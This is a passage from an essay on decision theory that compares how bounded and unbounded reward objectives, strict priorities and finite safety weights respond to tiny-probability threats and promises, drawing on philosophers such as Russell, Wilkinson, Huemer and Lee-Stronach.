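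| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives created by X | N | 0 | 0 |
| Lives created by Y | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Total with X | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Total with Y | n | n | 0 |

In terms of total value, X gives a slightly smaller chance (p instead of p + q) of a vastly larger payoff. If timidity is true, X is no better than Y for some probabilities and payoffs, even though neither option affects the other galaxy.

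The argument relies on *separability*, the principle that adding the same distant events to both options never changes which is better. Russell proves that separability can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be the St Petersburg game, and let X and Y now be games with the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome. W is better than either, so by separability, two copies of W, one here and one far away, are better than X here and Y far away.

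But we can arrange X and Y so that together they always give as many lives as two copies of W. We toss one extra coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives one less than twice the result of W. If it lands tails, they swap roles. Each game then has the required probabilities (½ for 1 life, ¼ for 3, ⅛ for 7, and so on). Since the total always equals two copies of W, two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

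Separability remains tenable if it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and this weaker principle is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. However, the intuition that distant events are irrelevant supports the general principle equally well, so Russell doubts that one can use that intuition to justify the restricted one.

Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. If fanaticism is false, an agent that is uncertain how many good lives people led there may have to prefer a risky option, even though it knows it would not prefer that option after learning the answer, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, but Russell shows that fanatics do the same thing, so the objection applies to them too. Take two independent St Petersburg games, one with slightly better prizes. The fanatic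 prefers the game with better prizes, but once it learns that game's result, which is always a finite number of lives, it prefers the other game.

Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's weaker arguments also have not been refuted, including the point that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence, since many people treat even a 1% risk as zero. More recent work takes more moderate positions. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the common-sense view against the arguments for fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, weighs both sides and concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes, excluding only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

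The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. A person can do this, but a program that maximises a fixed objective can't unless its designer builds in the exception, so the ceiling and floor on that objective matter a great deal.

### A ceiling without a floor

Suppose an agent follows the variational objective and chooses between fixed plans, so it ranks them by expected reward. The best possible outcome has a reward of 0, the status quo has a reward of −1, and there is no worst outcome.

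A promise of the best outcome with a probability of one in a million, and the status quo otherwise, has an expected reward of

0.000001 × 0 + 0.999999 × (−1) = −0.999999

This is only 0.000001 better than the status quo. Nobody can make the promise more attractive without raising its probability, because no outcome has a reward above 0.

A threat of −10,000,000 with the same probability has an expected reward of

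0.000001 × (−10,000,000) + 0.999999 × (−1) = −10.999999

To escape the threat, the agent will accept any sure loss below 9.999999. The person making the threat can extract more by threatening something worse. To escape a threat of minus one trillion, the agent will accept a sure loss of almost a million. From this status quo, a chance p of the best outcome is worth at most p, but avoiding a chance p of losing L is worth pL, which has no limit. The agent is therefore timid about promises and reckless about threats, so it would turn down Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but pay Yudkowsky's, who threatens harm.

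Expected free energy gives the same result with a small correction for entropy. A one-in-a-million uncertainty has an entropy of about 0.0000148, so the promise is worth about 0.0000158 instead of 0.000001. The agent also prefers a one-in-a-million chance of losing up to 14.8 units to no risk at all, because the added entropy outweighs the expected loss. But entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it can't offset a threatened loss that keeps growing.

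Even for promises, the ceiling protects the agent only if it is not too far above the status quo. Russell cites an estimate by Bostrom on which lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. If a charity sets its ceiling at 10³⁰ lives, a 10⁻²⁴ chance of reaching the ceiling is worth a million lives. The charity isn't fanatical by Wilkinson's definition, since it would give up less than one life for a 10⁻³¹ chance of reaching it, but most people would still find its choices fanatical.

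### When every option is infinitely bad

Without a floor, expected reward can be minus infinity even if every outcome has a finite reward. Suppose an agency's reward is minus the number of deaths, and a pathogen, if it escapes, kills 2 people with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. The expected number of deaths is infinite, so a plan with a 1% risk of escape ties with one that has a 50% risk. Assigning an accident a probability of zero produced the same tie, but here no outcome has a probability of zero.

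A limit on the number of deaths removes the problem. If the pathogen can kill at most eight billion people, the expected number of deaths after an escape is about 34, so the expected number of deaths is 0.34 under the first plan and 17 under the second.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a related case in which programs design their own successors and the designs with the highest "fitness" spread. Even if the population's fitness converges to a good value, a small chance of one catastrophic program can drive expected utility to minus infinity. In the paper's example, this can happen because utility is the logarithm of fitness, which falls without limit as fitness approaches zero, just as reward does when the probability of optimality approaches zero. If average utility at each level of fitness is continuous and bounded, expected utility also converges.

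*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that the problem can affect every policy. It considers an idealised agent that gives a positive probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, with a computable lower bound on each probability. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. The main theorem covers utilities with no upper limit, but a corollary shows that if a program can find perceptions with arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity. If utility also never exceeds 0, no positive terms offset the negative ones, so expected utility is minus infinity.

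The proof compares how fast badness can grow with how fast probability shrinks. It uses the largest number that any of the first j programs in a list of all programs prints before stopping. As j increases, this number repeatedly overtakes every function that a program can calculate. For each such number, one can write a short program for an environment at least that bad. The lower bound on the environment's probability shrinks at a rate that a program can calculate, so for infinitely many j, the badness is greater than 1 divided by the probability. Each of these environments lowers expected utility by at least one unit.

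Comparing policies by their differences doesn't solve the problem, because the sum of the differences doesn't converge either. The environments in the proof cancel out because the agent's actions don't affect them, but a slightly longer program can make the disaster depend on the agent's next action. In some of these environments one action leads to disaster, and in others the other action does.

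De Blanc suggests several solutions, such as considering fewer environments or giving the agent a utility that doesn't depend only on perceptions, and says that the simplest may be to bound the utility. A bound requires a floor as well as a ceiling. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves the same point for a simpler kind of agent: if a program can calculate the utility function, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded. These results don't apply to an agent with finitely many possible outcomes, such as those in most experiments, because its expected reward is always finite.

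### The same threats under exact inference

The exact-inference objective ranks plans by E[exp(R)], and exp(R) has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0. The next table gives the sure change in reward, from a status quo of −1, that the agent treats as equal to each prospect.

| One-in-a-million chance of | Variational objective | Exact-inference objective |
|---|---|---|
| The best outcome, 0 | +0.000001 | +0.0000017 |
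| −20 | −0.000019 | −0.000001 |
| −10 million | −9.999999 | −0.000001 |
| −1 trillion | About −1 million | −0.000001 |

The agent is not fanatical about either good or bad outcomes. However bad the threatened outcome is, a threat with probability p lowers the agent's objective by at most −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. This is the optimism about luck that Levine warns of, applied to threats.

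The drawback is that the agent barely distinguishes a bad outcome from a far worse one. exp(R) is about two billionths for a reward of −20 and practically zero for a reward of −10 million. Suppose the agent must choose between −20 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome and −10 million otherwise. The certain option scores −20 and the gamble scores log(0.000001) ≈ −13.8, so the agent takes the gamble, although its expected reward is about −10 million. Beckstead and Thomas argue that agents with a floor tend to take extreme risks like this when the outcomes are bad, and they regard this as a strong reason to doubt that bad outcomes have a floor.

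A smaller inverse temperature, β, moves the point at which outcomes become indistinguishable. With β at one ten-millionth, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of −10 million justifies a certain loss of about 6.3, and no threat of that probability justifies a loss of more than about 10. So β limits how much a catastrophe can affect a decision, even if the designer chose β for other reasons.

If exp(r) is a weight instead of a probability, the exact-inference objective has a floor but no ceiling. A one-in-a-million chance of a reward of +20 raises its score from −1 to about 6.2, and larger promises raise it without limit. The combinations are:

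| | Reward at most 0 | Reward with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Variational objective | Fanatical about threats only | Fanatical about both |
| Exact-inference objective | Fanatical about neither | Fanatical about promises only |

### Adding a floor

A designer can keep the variational objective without its vulnerability to threats by clipping the reward, so that any reward below some level −F counts as −F. With F = 1,000, avoiding a one-in-a-million threat justifies a sure loss of at most 0.000999, and expected reward is never below −1,000.

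The level has to be low enough that the agent still guards against real dangers, but high enough that a mugger can't extort much from it. If F is one trillion, the agent will give up at most about a million units to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and at most 0.00000001 units to avoid a threat with probability 10⁻²⁰. This protects the agent from muggers only if its probabilities are reliable at that scale. If it assigns a mugger's story a probability of 10⁻⁹ because it has never learned to use smaller numbers, it will still give up as much as about 1,000 units.

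Near the floor, the agent becomes reckless in the everyday sense. With F = 1,000, it prefers a gamble with a 2% chance of returning to the status quo and a 98% chance of −1 billion over a certain −990, because clipping raises −1 billion to −1,000 and the gamble's expected score is then −980. At the floor, it has no reason to prevent further harm. A curve that levels off gradually preserves the order of the outcomes, but the differences in score between the worst ones still shrink towards zero.

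Many agents have a lower bound on total reward that nobody chose as a safeguard. If the reward at each step is at least −1 and the agent discounts by γ = 0.99 per step, its total discounted reward can't be lower than −100, even over an infinite future.

In active inference, one can mix C with a uniform distribution. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and the designer gives the uniform distribution a weight of 1%:

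C′(s) = 0.99 × C(s) + 0.01 × 1/1,000,000

Now every outcome has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, so no surprise exceeds 18.4, and a one-in-a-million threat can add at most 0.0000184 to expected surprise. Unlike clipping, mixing preserves the order of the outcomes, but it leaves the worst ones almost equally bad. For example, it shrinks the gap between log-preferences of −30 and −1,000 from 970 to about 0.000009. Lowering the floor to −10 million would require giving the uniform distribution a weight with more than four million zeros after the decimal point.

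Mixing can't create a floor when there are infinitely many outcomes, because some log-preferences are arbitrarily low whatever one mixes in. An active inference agent of this kind can therefore always be swayed by some sufficiently terrible threat. A designer can still make the necessary threat extremely large by letting C fall slowly. If C gives d deaths a probability of 1/((d + 1)(d + 2)), surprise grows only like 2 log d. A threat with a one-in-a-million chance of happening would need a number of deaths with more than two million digits to justify accepting a certain increase of 10 in surprise. The pathogen that kills 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ has a finite expected surprise, though this becomes infinite if it kills 2 to the power 2ⁿ people with the same probabilities. The drawback is that the agent counts the step from one death to ten as worse than the step from a million to two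 million.

### Should an agent fear threats more than it values promises?

There is some reason to accept the asymmetry. People often take precautions against unlikely harms. In Russell's example, a woman with a slight cough skips her mother's birthday to avoid infecting her grandfather with COVID-19. The risk is far greater than one in a million, but the reasoning is the same, and few people think she should ignore the risk. Tarsney expects many people to find fanaticism about losses less counterintuitive than fanaticism about gains.

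A ceiling on value is also more plausible than a floor. A life that is already extremely long and happy may gain little from another century. Beckstead and Thomas doubt even this, but they are more sceptical about a floor, because another year of misery doesn't seem less bad when it follows many others. A designer who agrees might think that a reward with a ceiling and no floor represents value more accurately than one with both.

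However, the reasons for rejecting a floor often count against the ceiling too. If every additional person in misery matters as much as the last, it is hard to see why additional happy people should matter less and less. As Tarsney points out, the formal arguments for and against fanaticism apply to gains and losses alike, so they do not support treating the two differently. These encodings have a ceiling because they use probabilities, so the ceiling is not evidence about what is good.

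The asymmetry also makes the agent easy to exploit. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster and make it depend on the agent's next action can control what the agent does, while someone who makes an equally unlikely offer of help has almost no influence.

A more serious objection concerns choices about the whole future. Suppose human extinction has a reward of minus one billion, and a flourishing future has the highest possible reward, 0. If the future has a one-in-a-million chance of containing suffering with a reward of −10¹⁶, and will otherwise flourish, its expected reward is −10 billion. The agent then prefers extinction, and no improvement in the flourishing future can change this. If the possible suffering is bad enough, the agent makes the same choice at any probability above zero. A floor at minus one trillion would reverse the decision in this example, since the expected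 reward of the future would then be only minus one million. But the agent would also treat suffering at the floor and suffering ten thousand times worse as equally bad.

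## Are strict priorities themselves fanatical?

A floor and a ceiling limit how much a tiny probability can matter, but only if the agent measures everything on one scale. An agent with strict priorities has a separate scale for each priority. Suppose the plant manager's first utility is −1 for a fatal accident and 0 otherwise, and the second is profit, which ranges from £0 to £10m. A new process would certainly earn the full £10m, but it would raise the accident risk by one in a billion.

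| Plan | First expected utility | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old process | −0.001 | £0 |
| Adopt the new one | −0.001000001 | £10m |

The manager keeps the old process. Both utilities are bounded, yet a difference in the ninth decimal place decides the choice. The manager would choose the same way if the extra risk were one in a trillion, or if the second utility measured the health of a million people instead of profit.

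Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism doesn't quite cover strict priorities, because it requires the prize to grow as its probability shrinks. Under a strict order, the stakes can stay the same. A mugger can threaten a single death instead of an enormous number, and the manager will hand over the year's profit as long as paying makes a death even slightly less likely.

Under a strict priority, even a small chance of gaining a higher good can also override any amount of lesser goods. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Training almost anybody as an artist has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If every such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

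A strict order can also leave the lower priorities with no effect on decisions, because they only break ties. Learning agents miss ties because their estimates contain errors, but even an agent that knew every risk perfectly would rarely find one. For example, changing the paint supplier alters the number of lorries entering the site, which changes the accident risk very slightly.

### The objection to absolute rules

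Moral philosophers know this as a problem for absolute prohibitions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who holds that one must never intentionally kill an innocent person then has to decide how sure of the skier's guilt one must be before shooting him.

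Huemer finds a fault in each possible answer. If the rule forbids any action that might break it, it forbids almost everything, since any action might break a promise one has forgotten making. If it forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 5% chance that the skier is innocent, below which good enough consequences can justify shooting.

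Lexicographic expected utility is a milder form of the first answer. It doesn't rule out every risky plan, since the manager can always pick the safest one. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, gives the example of someone who must play Russian roulette on a stranger with either five or six bullets in the gun. Both acts are wrong, though using five bullets is better. But under a strict order, the manager must still turn down £10m over a one-in-a-billion risk.

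A threshold would let the manager take the money, but it creates a different problem. Suppose two skiers are on separate slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. One may shoot either skier, whatever one does about the other. But shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the threshold.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the threshold by arguing that if the rule protects each skier separately, there is no reason to add their chances together. Huemer tests this kind of limit on a soldier in a just war, who may not expose any one innocent person to more than a 10% risk of death. The soldier can end the war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it,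 along with a million innocent inhabitants. The limit forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

### A million small risks

The two skiers put the agent only slightly over the limit. With enough choices, the excess can be as large as one likes. If each choice carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a death, the chance of at least one death over a million choices is

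1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and over ten million choices it is 99.995%. A manager who ignores risks below one in 500,000 would accept each of these choices for a pound. Offered all of them as a single policy worth £1m, the same manager would have to refuse, and would refuse at any price.

One could limit the total risk instead. A 1% limit is reached after about 10,050 choices, and the next choice is then forbidden even though it is just like the others. It is also unclear whose choices count toward the total. Huemer points out that if everyone's choices count, courts must demand stronger and stronger proof as convictions accumulate. If only a jury's own choices count, one jury may convict at 95% certainty while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

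The slack in lexicographic reinforcement learning builds up in the same way. If an agent may always take an action whose risk is one in a million higher than that of the safest action, its total risk can reach the same 63% over a million steps.

### Which risks may an agent ignore?

Lee-Stronach combines a threshold with lexicographic expected utility. In his example, an official can raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers, but pedestrian safety has strict priority. The official applies the threshold to odds, ignoring any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the likeliest alternative.

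| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety if they are | Expected safety | Expected safety with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 | 0 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | −2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Adding the threshold changes the official's decision from keeping the limit to raising it. Lee-Stronach presents this as the intuitive result. But the passengers' pleasure doesn't affect either decision. The threshold reverses the ranking on safety itself by deleting the larger of two expected losses.

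Lee-Stronach lets the threshold vary with the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available, and recommends the one that would have the best expected results if the official followed it as a rule. This is sensible for a person who would otherwise spend all her time investigating conspiracy theories. But an agent that can calculate tiny risks without using time or effort best serves its first priority by setting the threshold to zero. Lee-Stronach concedes that the problem of low risks may return for agents more capable than we are.

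The verdict can also depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, as Martin Smith shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose the agent ignores any outcome less likely than one in five million. A friend has a headache, and the agent can hand over a pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. If the agent treats poisoning as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, so the agent must not hand over a pill. If the agent treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent ignores them all. If it treats each harmless pill as a separate outcome too, it ignores everything that could happen. Lee-Stronach's odds rule prevents this last result because it always keeps the most likely outcome, but splitting outcomes can still change its verdicts.

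Martin Smith proposes judging whether a risk can be ignored by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than by its probability. On this view, one may ignore the risk of a fatal crash on a short drive to the pharmacy, because a crash would call for a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile would need no such explanation, so one may not ignore that risk, however small its probability.

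This stops the verdict from depending on the description, but at the extremes it seems to me no easier to accept than a probability threshold. If one pill in a trillion is poisoned, the friend still has to put up with the headache. And by Smith's axioms, "A or B happens" is only as abnormal as the more normal of the two. A crash somewhere in a million equally safe drives is therefore as abnormal as a crash on one particular drive, so an agent that may ignore a crash on that drive may also ignore a crash somewhere in the million, even at a probability of 63%.

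Smith makes a point that matters for encodings that use zeros. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the agent neglects outcomes below a threshold of 0.1%. If the agent learns that the first outcome will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 1%, which is above the threshold. An agent that had stored that probability as zero could not make this update, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Smith therefore keeps the full probabilities and applies the threshold again at each decision.

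### A weight as a soft threshold

Huemer would give up infinite weight altogether. If breaking a rule for certain counts for W, a probability p of breaking it counts for pW. The variational objective does the same when the manager multiplies the first priority by a finite weight λ and adds the second. If total profit has a range of 10, in millions of pounds, safety decides every choice in which the risks differ by more than 10/λ. Below that, the two trade. With λ at one million:

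| Extra risk of an accident | Profit that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £1bn, which is out of range |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10m, the whole range |
| 1 in a million | £1m |
| 1 in a billion | £1,000 |

The manager now adopts the new process. The calculation includes every risk, so the choice does not depend on how finely anyone describes the outcomes.

The weighted score also limits accumulated risk, provided that the range of 10 applies to the whole run. However many steps the run has, the best policy on the weighted score can't be riskier than the safest available policy by more than 10/λ, or one in 100,000, because the extra profit could not offset a larger risk. If each step has its own range of 10, a million steps have a range of 10 million, and the bound no longer rules anything out. An agent that can earn £2m per step at a risk of one in a million will do so every time, and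 its total risk over a million steps will again reach 63%.

A related proposal keeps strict priority between outcomes that are certain and gives it up only between gambles. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that moral absolutists can answer the objection from risk with orthodox expected utility theory, and Lee-Stronach develops a version in his thesis. Saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing headaches rises towards 10 without reaching it, so no number of cures outweighs a life. But a donor who can either cure ten thousand headaches, worth about 5, or take a 1% chance of saving a life, with an expected value of 0.1, should cure the headaches. The utility that ranked accidents and profits on a single line had the same property, which counted as a failure there because the manager wanted strict priority between gambles as well.

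Here, too, the answer depends on whether the limit applies to each donation separately or to all of them together. Suppose the donor receives the same sum again. If the earlier cures count, ten thousand more are worth only about 0.001, and the money should go towards saving a life. If they don't, the cures are again worth 5. Three donations counted separately would then be worth 15, more than a life, and paying in instalments would be better than paying the same total at once. Counting them together avoids this, but Smith objects that it values people's wellbeing unequally, since a headache matters less merely because others have had theirs cured.

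### Threats from below

So far, profit has had a range of 10. A reward that is the logarithm of a likelihood has an upper bound but no lower bound, so its range is infinite and no λ is large enough.

Suppose λ is one million and the manager must choose between a certain fatal accident with the best possible finances, and perfect safety with a financial loss of 2 million units. The scores are −1 million and −2 million, so the manager chooses the accident. Even a very unlikely loss can have this effect if it is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 trillion units lowers the expected score by 10 million, and the manager would cause a death to avoid it. Raising λ a thousandfold only makes the required loss a thousand times larger.

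Promises of money can't do this. If the plant's finances are 10 units below the ceiling, no offer of money justifies an extra risk of more than one in 100,000. The weight therefore protects the first priority against offers of money but not against threats of financial loss. A strict order is less fanatical when faced with such threats, because under it no financial loss can justify extra risk to the first priority.

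In active inference, the problem is worse when there are infinitely many outcomes. If C gives some outcome with an accident a positive probability q, only finitely many outcomes can be at least that probable. So if infinitely many outcomes involve no accident, the agent prefers a certain accident to all but finitely many of them. Lowering q lets more accident-free outcomes rank above the accident, but still only finitely many. Setting q to zero brings back the tie between all plans that carry some risk of an accident.

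The exact-inference objective limits how far financial losses can override safety more than the variational objective does. Suppose the manager again gives accidents a likelihood of 0 and shrinks the financial reward, r₂, so that safe outcomes have a likelihood of exp(r₂/λ). If r₂ stays between −10 and 0, differences in risk above 10/λ decide the choice, as they do under the variational objective. If r₂ has no lower bound, a financial loss can at worst reduce the likelihood to 0 as well. The agent may then treat ruin as equal to a death, but never as worse, so a one-in-a-million risk of ruin justifies at most about a one-in-a-million increase in accident risk.

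For the variational objective, clipping the second reward at −10 and leaving the first alone restores the finite range. The clipping has to apply to the total, because losses clipped separately at each step would still add up. The usual drawback, indifference between the worst losses, seems acceptable when those losses are only financial and the agent is supposed to care much more about something else.

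### How much is exactness worth?

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the case for strictness with a path that has to get past an unsafe region. An agent with a finite penalty or a small permitted amount of risk cuts across a corner of the region to shorten the path, while a lexicographic agent goes around it. They suggest using lexicographic objectives to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment it must not leave. They also say that these objectives are appropriate only where the goals really cannot be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

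The sandbox is a favourable example for another reason. Strict priorities work best when many options have exactly zero chance of violating them, because ties are then common and lower priorities can decide between the options. Huemer considers whether a rule about intentions could provide this certainty in ethics. A pilot can't be sure that no civilians will die, but perhaps he can be sure that he doesn't intend it. Huemer doubts that this helps the absolutist much, since the absolutist must still decide how likely it must be that people are innocent before intentionally harming them is forbidden. A ban on sending a particular command is easier to apply, because an agent can tell for certain whether it is sending that command. But how well the ban works depends on the designer's judgement about which commands carry too much risk.

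When the first priority is an outcome in the world, I think giving up exactness is mostly an improvement. A strict agent's choice can depend on a difference of one in a trillion, and nobody can estimate the accident risk of a chemical plant to twelve decimal places. With λ at one million, an error of that size is worth £1. Huemer adds that a finite weight can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and asks what evidence could favour an absolute rule over such a weight.

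An absolutist can object that λ puts a price on life. A λ of one million values a fatal accident at £1 trillion, and someone who thinks lives have no price will reject even a high one. Lee-Stronach makes the more general point that a moral theory should be judged by its reasons, so an awkward model may only show that someone has chosen the wrong model. Still, when the range of profit is finite, the weighted manager departs from strict priority only where risks differ by less than 10/λ. With λ at a trillion, that is one in 100 billion. The absolutist has to hold that differences in risk this small are worth giving up £10m to avoid. If financial losses are unbounded, there is no such limit, and a large enough threatened loss can make the manager accept a certain death at any λ.
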